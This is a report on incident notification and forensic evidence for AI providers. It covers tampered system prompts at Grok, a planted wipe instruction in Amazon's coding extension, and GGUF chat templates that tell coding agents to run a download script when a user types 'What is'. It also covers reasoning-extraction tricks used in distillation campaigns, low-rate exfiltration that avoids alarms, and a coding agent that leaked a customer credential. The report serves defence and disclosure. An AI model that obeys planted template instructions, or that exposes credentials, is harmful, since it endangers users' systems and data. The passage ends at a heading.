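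Customers also have to be reachable. Google sends notices to an email address the customer nominates, and Amazon may contact an administrator by any means it chooses. If the nominated address belongs to someone who has left, the provider can keep its promise to notify without anyone at the customer reading the warning.

### The UK code and US federal contracts

The UK government's voluntary code goes further than these contracts, because its duties to inform people don't depend on customer data. Developers "shall" tell system operators about security threats that the developers can't resolve, and operators must pass the information on to end-users. The communication should describe the risk, its potential impact and recommended actions. This duty was probably meant for weaknesses such as prompt injection, but the wording also fits stolen weights well, since nobody can get the copy back.

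Operators must also proactively inform end-users of security-relevant updates and explain them clearly. A provider would fall short of this if it replaced a poisoned model with a clean one without telling the operator why. During and after an incident, developers and operators "should" help end-users and others affected to contain the damage, under a process agreed in contracts. The code uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, which apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. It sets no deadline for any of these notices, so a customer that cites the code in a contract needs to add one.

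US federal agencies get stronger terms from cloud companies. FedRAMP is the government's programme for approving the security of cloud services. In 2025, its incident procedures required approved providers to report suspected and confirmed incidents to affected agencies within one hour of identifying them. These included any actual or potential loss of integrity in the service or its data. An unauthorised change to a hosted model's system prompt would plausibly qualify, even though the rules weren't written for AI models. FedRAMP has been rewriting its procedures, so a seller should check the current version.

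Defence contractors have a separate duty under the clause DFARS 252.204-7012 to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects a system that handles protected defence information. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The clause covers actions with a "potentially adverse effect" on such a system, so a contractor can't wait for proof that data left it. It wouldn't normally cover a theft from a commercial system that holds no defence information.

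### When a customer needs notice although no data leaked

A customer's need for notice depends largely on what it did with the model's answers. Suppose three firms use a model during the nine hours after someone alters it and before it is restored. An insurer that used it to advise people on their cover needs to contact those people. A software company that accepted 40 pieces of code from it has to review them all, and should start with any that handle logins or payments, because a planted flaw may go unnoticed for months. A shop that let it issue refunds should pause its agent and compare the refunds with its orders.

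A provider that can't reach everyone at once should start with customers whose models take actions. An agent with database access can delete records before anyone sees a warning, whereas a wrong answer in a queue does no harm until someone reads it.

When a filter has been off, customers need to know even if the model's ordinary answers were sound. A company that runs a homework helper for children may have relied on the provider's filter to block violent or sexual content. The company can search its logs for what got through and switch on its own filter, but only if it knows which filter failed and when. A customer that used the model to sort invoices probably doesn't need to do anything.

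The theft of a model usually gives customers little to act on unless their product has to withstand attacks. For example, a company's assistant might read incoming email and send replies. If an attacker uses the provider's service to search for a prompt injection that works, the provider can log every attempt and close the account. With a stolen copy, the attacker can make a million attempts in private and send the company only the one that worked.

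*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this danger is real. The researchers used openly available models to search for strings of text that made a model ignore its safety training. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers didn't have. An attacker with the target's exact weights wouldn't need to rely on attacks transferring from other models. The attacker would still lack the customer's system prompt and filters, so an attack that works on the stolen copy can fail against the customer's product.

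After a theft, a customer in this position can require a person to approve the assistant's riskier actions, remove permissions the assistant doesn't need, and move to another model when one is ready. Once the provider has shut the intruder out, it should therefore tell customers with such agents before it tells the rest.

### Grok's altered prompts

After users found Grok's February 2025 instruction about Elon Musk and Donald Trump, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin posted a series of replies on X, which were the closest thing to a notice. He said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. He didn't say when the change began or ended, so a customer could have distrusted Grok's recent answers about misinformation and the two men but couldn't have known how far back to look.

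xAI's notice in May was better. On the evening of 15 May, the company posted a statement on X about the change that had made Grok bring up "white genocide". It said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May and affected the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, but it named nobody. Besides publishing its prompts on GitHub and tightening its reviews, xAI promised a 24-hour monitoring team to catch bad answers its automated systems missed.

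Someone who had relied on Grok's replies could use the start time xAI gave, although it was uncertain by an hour because xAI labelled it "PST" when California was on daylight time. xAI didn't give an end time, which was a bigger omission. The company also didn't quote the altered instruction or name its political topic, so a reader who hadn't seen the news would not have known what to check. Businesses that reached Grok through xAI's programming interface could infer from the reference to the bot on X that the change hadn't affected them, but xAI could have told them in one more sentence whether it had.

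Two months later xAI showed that it could give this information. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages after a faulty update by xAI itself, with no tampering involved. xAI disclosed that the update had been active for 16 hours, quoted instructions that had contributed to the behaviour, and said the underlying model was not the cause. Customers can use those facts to decide what to recheck, although a provider may not have enough evidence on the first day to work out how long customers were exposed.

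A customer can compare xAI's published prompt with last week's version and ask about any change that xAI hasn't announced. This helps only if somebody checks regularly, and only with changes to the prompt.

### Amazon's coding extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that many programmers use through an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an outsider inserted a destructive instruction into the official extension. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then included that code in version 1.84.0, published on 17 July through the editor's marketplace. The editor installs updates automatically by default, so programmers could receive the code without doing anything.

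The planted code was meant to start Amazon's command-line assistant and tell it to erase the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker had altered the software around the model to send it a harmful instruction, but the model itself was unchanged. A syntax error stopped the code from working, and Amazon said that no customer resources were affected.

Amazon published its bulletin on 23 July, the same day that the news site 404 Media reported the attack. According to BleepingComputer, Amazon released a clean version, 1.85.0, the next day. 404 Media found that Amazon had removed 1.84.0 from the extension's version history without a note explaining why. In a statement to the press, Amazon described moving to the new version as an added precaution, but in a later security advisory it told users to remove every installation of 1.84.0.

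Amazon's notice was late, but easier to act on than xAI's. With only the version number, 1.84.0, a company could search all its programmers' computers in an afternoon and remove the extension only where it found that version. The syntax error was also good evidence for the claim of no harm, because outside researchers could check it in the public code. But if the code had worked, users would have been exposed for six days before the warning. Silently deleting a version is a poor substitute for notice, because it stops new installations but leaves the bad copy on machines that already have it.

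### Reaching people who downloaded the model

A provider that publishes its weights may not know who has them. Hugging Face lets people download most public models without an account, and they can copy the files to other computers or upload them elsewhere under a new name. The provider can't switch off a bad version or write to the people using it.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones. All five used GGUF, a common file format for running models on a personal computer. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that builds the exact text given to the model before each reply. The template can act as a system prompt stored in the file, and the text it adds never appears in the chat window.

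Two accounts had uploaded the five models. One account, Mir2k, hid a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a place that software for running models never reads. The program gives an attacker remote control of a computer. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the templates so that each answer would begin with a command for the user to run, which would unpack the hidden program. The other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. Its templates contained instructions for any agent that could run commands to download and execute a script when the user typed a trigger phrase. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives that phrase as "What is", which almost every user will eventually type.

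Düzgün points out that Hugging Face's figure of 2,428 counts downloads, not people. Some people who downloaded the file never ran it, and some of the downloads may have been automated, so the headline is wrong to suggest that there were 2,428 victims.

What downloaders should do depends on when they got the file and whether they ran the hidden program. According to ThreatRoundup, copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contain the program but not the template that prompts the user to start it. People with those copies probably only need to delete them. Anyone who took a later copy and ran the command should treat the computer as compromised and change the passwords stored on it. Giving everyone the same instruction would either alarm the first group or leave the second in danger. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), an advisory on a fake OpenAI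 model with more than 200,000 downloads, makes a similar distinction. Its recommended actions are for people who had both copied the repository and run its programs.

Removing a model doesn't warn the people who already have it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of the files was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Its cryptographic hash matched that of the malicious file, but its name was slightly different, so anyone relying on a notice that gave only the Hugging Face names could have missed it.

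A notice to downloaders should therefore identify the file by its hash as well as its name. The hash also helps because, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an attacker can make the repository page show a clean template while the file people download contains a poisoned one. Converting the model to another format or compressing it changes the hash, but a poisoned template or backdoor may remain. The notice should therefore ask people who have made such copies to trace them back to the original download.

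These notices have to go where downloaders are likely to look:

- the model's own page, which the site should replace with a warning instead of an error message
- pages for models derived from the bad one, and other sites that carry copies
- public vulnerability databases and malware lists, which companies' security software checks automatically
- the makers of programs that run models, who could block known bad hashes when a user opens a file

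The last two can reach people who never read security news. They need precise technical details to work, and Düzgün published detection rules for this purpose. General advice to run an antivirus scan would have been less effective, because ordinary scanners didn't detect the compressed version of the hidden program.

A provider can also collect users' contact details before anything goes wrong. Hugging Face, for example, lets publishers require users to log in and share their contact details before they download a model. Users lose some privacy and convenience, and the list misses people who get the file from someone else. For a model that hospitals or banks are likely to run, a partial list is still far better than none. Smaller publishers could offer a voluntary list for security notices.

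### What planted secrets revealed about hosts

Customers can sometimes detect a leak before their provider does. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, described a test of this in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake secrets known as canaries. Some were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, which logged every attempt to use the keys. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it meant that someone or something had read that prompt.

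The researchers found attackers stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The largest case involved a couple of hundred keys, each sent in a single request during a few short windows in late October. The Hacker News reports that the thief took every request sent in those windows and tried some of the keys within hours. In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests used the "zero data retention" setting, under which a host isn't supposed to store a prompt after processing it.

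Some leaks required no break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered low prices, switched on logging and collected the prompts. One, apparently using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Separately, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems fetched the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

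The keys are much stronger evidence than the web addresses. Nobody has an innocent reason to log in with a stranger's cloud key and search the account for more passwords, but a security scanner may open a link automatically to check for malware. On 24 November the Chinese developer MiniMax said its monitoring system had extracted addresses from some requests, stored them in logs and visited some of them, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos hasn't named its laboratory, so the two cases may not be the same.

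It looks worse for the laboratory that someone posted one of the secret links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and that people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a log that kept only the links, such as the one MiniMax described, would explain this equally well. The episode proves that somebody kept part of a request, but not that they kept all of it.

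Dragos can't establish exactly where every leak happened, because a request may pass through several companies before it reaches the model. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and that several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. In the largest breach, some stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos reasonably inferred that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived, but it hasn't confirmed the cause.

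A host where no canary was touched isn't necessarily safe either. A thief might steal prompts for the business secrets in them and ignore the keys, or might recognise the keys as bait. If a thief takes 50 planted keys and has an independent 2% chance of trying each one, the chance that none raises an alarm is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The study measured only what happened to prompts, so it provides no evidence that anyone altered a model or stole weights at these hosts. It also can't show how common breaches are across the industry.

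The finding still gave customers of the three hosts enough reason to act. Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied these customers' requests too, since they had travelled alongside the planted ones. OpenRouter said on 22 November that it had removed three hosts, withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. KBY Technologies notes that neither company has said whether the three hosts OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter was right to write to customers whether or not the host had published anything, since many of them had probably never heard of the company that processed their prompts.

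Together AI, one of the hosts on OpenRouter's list of public notices, gave customers something specific to search for. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent put a login credential in a public repository, which let an outsider download samples of customers' prompts, including five planted credentials. The company named three models and four dates, from 24 June to 14 July, on which customers had sent most of the requests. A customer can check its logs for those dates and replace any password it finds, but it should also search the surrounding days because some requests were sent on other dates. The notice came on 21 November, so anyone who had the passwords in July had four months to use them.

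Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious than MiniMax. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had gone to third parties, apart from the visits to the web addresses. anoni.net reports that Atlas told users of three MiniMax models to treat every secret they had sent as exposed, and to revoke any keys and passwords they found in their prompts or outputs. Customers should follow Atlas's advice, because replacing a key usually takes minutes and MiniMax's assurance covers only the requests it checked. Customers can also put a few canaries of their own in their prompts, which might alert them months before the host does.

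## Evidence of how much was copied

A provider that suspects its model weights were stolen mostly has to work out from its own records what the intruder took. A planted password exposes a thief only if the thief tries it, which someone stealing weights may never do. The provider usually needs several kinds of record, because it can't prove from a storage log that a file left the company, or from a traffic record what the file was.

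### Logs, keys, traffic and accounts

Storage access logs are the first evidence to check. Providers usually keep weights in cloud storage, split into many files, and the storage service can log each request to read a file, with the account, network address, time and number of bytes sent. If one account read every file in a single night from an unfamiliar address, the provider should assume that the intruder has a complete copy. If a complete log records suspicious reads of only 12 files out of 400, the intruder probably got about 3% of the model from that source. But servers also read every file whenever they start up, so a busy service may log dozens of complete reads a day. If a thief uses a server's own login, the theft looks like another restart in the logs.

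Some companies discover after a break-in that they never logged reads of individual files. Amazon's cloud service, for example, doesn't record them unless the customer turns the feature on. An intruder with administrator rights can also switch logging off or delete existing logs. Either action usually leaves a trace in a separate log of administrative changes, so the provider should check that log for unexplained gaps. It should keep both logs in an account that the storage administrators can't alter.

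Records of key use are the best evidence that an intruder did not get usable weights. Providers normally encrypt stored weights, and a separate key service unlocks them and logs each request. An intruder who copied the encrypted files but never got the key cannot use them. The provider can rely on this only if the key log is complete and the intruder had no other way to get the unlocked weights. Servers that run the model often hold the weights unencrypted in memory, and someone who controls such a server can copy them without sending the key service a new request. The number of requests can also understate how many files were unlocked, because some services unlock many files with a single request.

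Records of outbound traffic set an upper limit on how much an intruder could have copied over the monitored network. If the servers that could read the weights sent only 40 GB to outside addresses during the whole intrusion, nobody took a 1 TB model by that route. A large total proves less, since the records give the destination and the number of bytes but not the contents. An intruder can make the transfer harder to tell apart from normal traffic by sending the data slowly, or to a storage company the provider already uses. They can also copy the files directly to their own account with the same cloud company, and that transfer may never cross the network the provider monitors.

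Criminals can carry out thefts of this size without a government's help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay.

A compromised account's permissions show what the intruder could have reached, and its login records show when. Neither proves that the intruder took anything, and the intruder may gain more permissions during the intrusion. In another case that Anthropic investigated, the intruders went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that lists only what the stolen account could open at the start may therefore leave out weights that the intruder reached later. It has to trace every account the intruder took over or created and cancel those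 accounts' active sessions, because a stolen session can keep working after an employee changes a password.

The provider also needs a list of the model versions the intruder could have reached, because it rarely has just one. Its storage may hold checkpoints (copies saved during training), compressed copies, backups, and research versions that were never trained to refuse dangerous requests. A thief could do more harm with these research versions than with the released model. The storage may also hold customers' modified versions, often as small add-on files that work with the shared model. These files are thousands of times smaller than the main model, so traffic records that rule out theft of the main model can't rule out theft of the add-ons.

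### Thirty days without logs

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. An intruder copying it out at 50 MB per second would need 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, and could finish overnight while staff are away.

Suppose the provider discovers an intrusion that began 120 days ago, but keeps its logs for only 90 days. It has no record of the first 30 days, when an intruder sending 50 MB per second could have copied out about 130 TB, enough for 130 copies of the model. This is the most that could have been sent at that rate, not an estimate of what was taken. Still, the provider may say only that it can't rule out a theft in those 30 days. It can add that it found no sign of one in the 90 days its logs cover, as long as it gives the dates.

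The intruder would have needed far less than 50 MB per second. The table gives the minimum steady speed needed to copy out each item within the 30 days.

| What the intruder takes | Size | Time at 50 MB per second | Slowest speed that finishes in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2 TB | 11.1 hours | 0.77 MB per second |
| The same model at one byte each | 1 TB | 5.6 hours | 0.39 MB per second |
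| The same model at half a byte each | 500 GB | 2.8 hours | 0.19 MB per second |
| A customer's add-on file | 500 MB | 10 seconds | 0.0002 MB per second |

An alarm set to detect sudden bursts of data would probably miss a thief who copied a model at 0.39 MB per second, which is less than a high-definition video stream typically uses.

Billing records can also help show how much was copied, because cloud companies charge for outgoing data and a provider's accountants may keep the bills for years. If the weights have their own storage account and its bill for the month of the incident covers only 3 GB of outgoing data, a terabyte almost certainly didn't leave by any route that the cloud company charges for. A bill for a whole company that normally sends out 400 TB a month is less useful, because an extra terabyte would add only 0.25%, too little for anyone to notice.

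A fixed limit on outgoing data caps how much could have been copied, even if the logs are gone. With a limit of 10 GB a day, the thief could have taken at most 300 GB in 30 days, less than a third of the one-byte model. This works only if the intruder couldn't raise or bypass the limit. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing bandwidth to protect its weights.

The gap also grows while the provider investigates, because automatic deletion keeps removing the oldest day of logs. If the deletion runs for another week, 30 missing days become 37. The provider should therefore stop it before anyone starts reading the logs, and should ask its cloud companies and contractors to stop deleting theirs.

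### Matching a suspected copy to the original

Sometimes the best evidence of a theft appears outside the company, when somebody publishes a model that resembles the provider's or sells access to one. If the published file is identical to the provider's, a matching cryptographic hash proves that it was copied. A thief is more likely to have compressed the model or trained it further, which changes the hash, so the provider then needs a statistical test.

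When both sets of weights are available, the provider can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each internal unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures whether the pairs tend to sit in the same positions. The units of a neural network have no natural order and training starts from random numbers, so unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in an independently trained model. Further training of a copied model changes its units but leaves them in the same positions.

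The researchers ran the test on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama, which gave 210 pairs. The test found all 69 related pairs. One model had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of what Meta had used to train the original. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu, a model that leaked from the French developer Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

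The test produces an exact p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the two models are unrelated. A provider that acts only on p-values below one in a million will therefore accuse about one in a million of the unrelated models it tests. But a thief can defeat the test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers.

Zhu and colleagues built a second version to deal with this. Each unit in the models they studied has two sets of incoming weights, and they believe a thief generally has to shuffle both sets in the same way to keep the model working. The second version pairs up the units twice, once with each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It separated related models from unrelated ones, and still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, although its results on 141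 pairs of unrelated models looked much like those of an exact test.

Often the provider can only send questions to the suspected copy and read the answers. Measuring how similar those answers are to its own model's isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared a suspect model's similarity to the provider's model with its similarity to unrelated models. They sent every model the same random snippets of text and recorded only the next token each one produced. The similarity of two models is the share of snippets for which they produce the same token. Suppose a suspect matches the provider's model on 1,200 of 3,000 snippets, or 40%, and matches no unrelated model on more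 than 25%. The test then calculates whether chance could explain the difference, correcting for the number of unrelated models compared.

The researchers tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 snippets, it found 80–90% of the models derived from another, and when it named a parent, it was right 90–95% of the time. It was right nearly every time when the researchers asked only about one suspected parent, as a provider normally would.

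These figures may overstate how well the test would work in a real theft. In the larger of the two collections, 383 of 531 models were derived from others, so a provider that screens thousands of mostly unrelated models should expect a higher share of false alarms. The results also depend heavily on the choice of unrelated models. With only four picked at random, the test was right less than 10% of the time in the more varied collection. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy further training can hide a model's origin, and they didn't test the method against people trying to disguise a copy. The largest model they tried had 4 billion parameters, compared with a trillion in the example above.

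A provider that recorded the order of its training data has a better option, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. The provider measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each piece of the training text, and checks whether that likelihood rises with the piece's position in the original order. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and an unrelated model would not reflect it.

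The researchers tested more than 40 further-trained versions of openly published models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around one in 100 million or lower for all but six of them. The false-alarm rate is exact, as in the first weight comparison, but with a threshold that strict, the test would have missed up to 15% of the copies.

The test works only if the provider kept the order of its training data, and it is easiest if the suspect service reveals the probabilities behind its answers. If the provider has only text that the suspect model wrote, it needs several hundred thousand tokens of it, or a few hundred if it's willing to retrain the last part of its own model several times on reshuffled data. If the original training run cost $100 million, each repeat of the last 1% would cost about $1 million.

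Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (February 2026) addresses the weak error control of earlier similarity tests. It proposes a method that returns a set of possible relatives and guarantees, at a confidence level the user picks, that the set includes all the true ones. At 95% confidence, up to one set in 20 would leave out a real relative.

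A match with a model that the provider never released is strong evidence that a copy got out. It does not show when or how, so the provider still needs its logs to find out whether the copy came from its own servers, a cloud company or a contractor. Some developers plant a distinctive hidden response in a model so that they can recognise it later, and planting a different one for each host could identify the source of a leak. But the developer has to modify the model to add these responses, and further training can erase them. The lack of a match proves very little, because the provider cannot test a copy that the thief keeps private.

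### Anthropic's February 2026 accusation

None of these tests is designed to detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a model trained on another's outputs as independent, because it started from its own random weights. A provider therefore has to prove distillation mainly from its account records, as Anthropic tried to do in February 2026 when it accused three Chinese companies of distillation. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 (less than 1% of the total) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

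Anthropic had to establish who was behind the accounts and that they were collecting training data, since an engineer at a rival company might use Claude for ordinary work. To identify them, it relied on network addresses, details of the companies' infrastructure and request metadata (the technical information that accompanies each request), with some corroboration from industry partners. It said the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

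The evidence of purpose came mostly from the prompts. DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced a finished answer. An ordinary user would rarely want this, but it makes good training material. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, although any heavy user might have done the same.

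Anthropic said it was publishing the account to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter, but the account only described the evidence. It gave no network addresses, lists of accounts, logs or dates for the three campaigns, and only one example of a prompt, which Anthropic had reworded. It also counted exchanges instead of tokens, though an exchange could be anything from a single line to a long computer program.

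Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the metadata, because publishing it could have shown the companies which identifying details to remove. It could still have let an independent examiner check a sample of the logs and publish the result. Without such a check, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's statement that it had "high confidence" in each attribution.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic had something to gain from a dramatic account, since it used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Some of the response concerned Anthropic's own conduct instead. Fortune (2026) pointed to the $1.5 billion that the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic but has no bearing on whether the three companies ran the accounts.

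The resale market makes it harder to measure how much any one laboratory copied. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so people there buy access through proxy services known as transfer stations. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) notes that their customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some of the services also save their customers' conversations and sell them to companies that train models. A provider that attributes all of a proxy's traffic to one laboratory will therefore overcount what that laboratory copied, and it will miss a laboratory that only bought saved conversations. Anthropic's use of metadata and prompt patterns reduces the risk of overcounting, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

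### Later accusations in 2026

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic said that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The public learned of the letter partly through a Reuters story, which AsiaOne ran as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Unlike the February post, the letter gave dates for the campaign, 22 April to 5 June.

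Alibaba didn't respond to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Arguments about Anthropic's motives don't show whether those accounts belonged to Alibaba.

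Anthropic's September report named seven companies and gave counts for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and trained its Qwen models on the results |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training |
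| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected customers who used coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations to Claude |
| SenseTime | No count | | Bought users' conversations with Claude from data sellers |
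| MiniMax | No count | | Set up its own proxy service through a shell company |

These figures are much larger than the earlier ones. DeepSeek's count was 150,000 in the February account, while the new count is 12.1 million in two weeks. The June letter's figure for Alibaba averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the two Alibaba counts are comparable, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach the September total. Either the traffic more than tripled after 5 June, or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed, in which case the June figure was too low.

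The September counts don't measure how much of Claude's ability the companies copied. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's totals include requests that Claude answered for their customers, and Moonshot may have kept only some of the answers. A small number of exchanges can also be valuable. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

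Anthropic normally gives users a coded reference to Claude's full reasoning instead of the text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security firm Xint found a related flaw in how OpenAI compacts conversations, which let Xint's researchers move reasoning from one model to another.

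Anthropic's findings also support the doubts about proxies. Some accounts in one pool that Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Conversations that SenseTime bought from data sellers would look like normal use in Anthropic's logs, because real users had held them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, likewise considers direct campaigns easier to stop than the trade in other people's conversations.

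In their joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies, five of which Anthropic had also named. The sixth is StepFun. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. This agreement usefully supports Anthropic's account, though some of the agencies' evidence may have come from Anthropic.

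The advisory also has some odd details. The agencies say DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, while training its R1 and V3 models. But two of the American models they list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes openly under a licence that allows almost any use.

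Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Several organisations now describe the same practice, so it is very likely real and widespread. That doesn't show how much Chinese models owe to it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's wider AI industry.

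### Who needs to hear about distillation

Most of a provider's customers don't need a notice about distillation, because there is nothing they need to do. But the provider should notify customers the same day if the proxy services have stolen their keys and used them to reach the model.

The accused companies' customers may have more reason to want a notice. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, and that those customers believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. One customer, an engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned company, sent requests containing internal code and working passwords from several firms. Xiaomi's traffic included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Many of them had reached Xiaomi's models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, but Anthropic had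 no sign that the traffic included Americans' data.

If Anthropic is right, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi should have told these people, and may also owe notices under data protection law. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Moonshot had done so. The routing services could warn their users, since they know who sent requests to which model. A company that used Kimi or DeepSeek for coding in the summer of 2026 can replace any passwords it sent on the basis of the public report alone. A provider that finds a stranger's working password in traffic like this should normally tell the owner, but few people would expect Anthropic to warn the Russian defence agency whose database credentials appeared in DeepSeek's requests.

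Other AI developers need the details fastest. Zhipu used Claude to grade answers it was collecting from another American company's best model, so Anthropic could see part of an attack on a competitor. A private warning with account details and prompt patterns would let that competitor search its own logs. The senators who received Anthropic's June letter could change the law but not search those logs. The letter asked for penalties on Chinese laboratories, so it worked more as lobbying than as an incident notice. Uren doubts that Washington will impose serious penalties while it is trying to avoid a wider trade dispute with China.

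The case for notifying regulators of each campaign is weaker. Distillation doesn't take the weights themselves, so reporting rules written for stolen weights mostly don't cover it. Extending those rules would produce a very large number of reports, since large providers ban fraudulent accounts all the time. A regular summary would be more useful, particularly if every provider gave the dates, the number of tokens, the basis for each attribution and its confidence in it. Officials could then add up the figures and ask to inspect the logs behind the most serious claims. But a campaign aimed at a dangerous skill, such as Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking ability, is worth reporting to security agencies immediately.

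NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This could create a new need to inform customers, because a legitimate company that sends many similar prompts, for instance to sort a million insurance claims, could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why. A provider that adopts this tactic should say in its terms that it may alter responses, keep a record of every account it affects, and promptly tell any customer it wrongly suspected.

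## Evidence of what was altered and who was affected

An intruder who can read a model's weights can sometimes also overwrite them, so a provider investigating a theft must also check whether customers are still getting the model it released. It should first compare the weight files with a trusted record, then check the system prompt and settings against their change history, and finally test the model's answers against those of a saved earlier version. Comparing files takes minutes or hours and gives a definite answer. Testing behaviour can take days and gives only a probability, but it can catch changes that leave the files and settings intact.

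### Files, settings and behaviour

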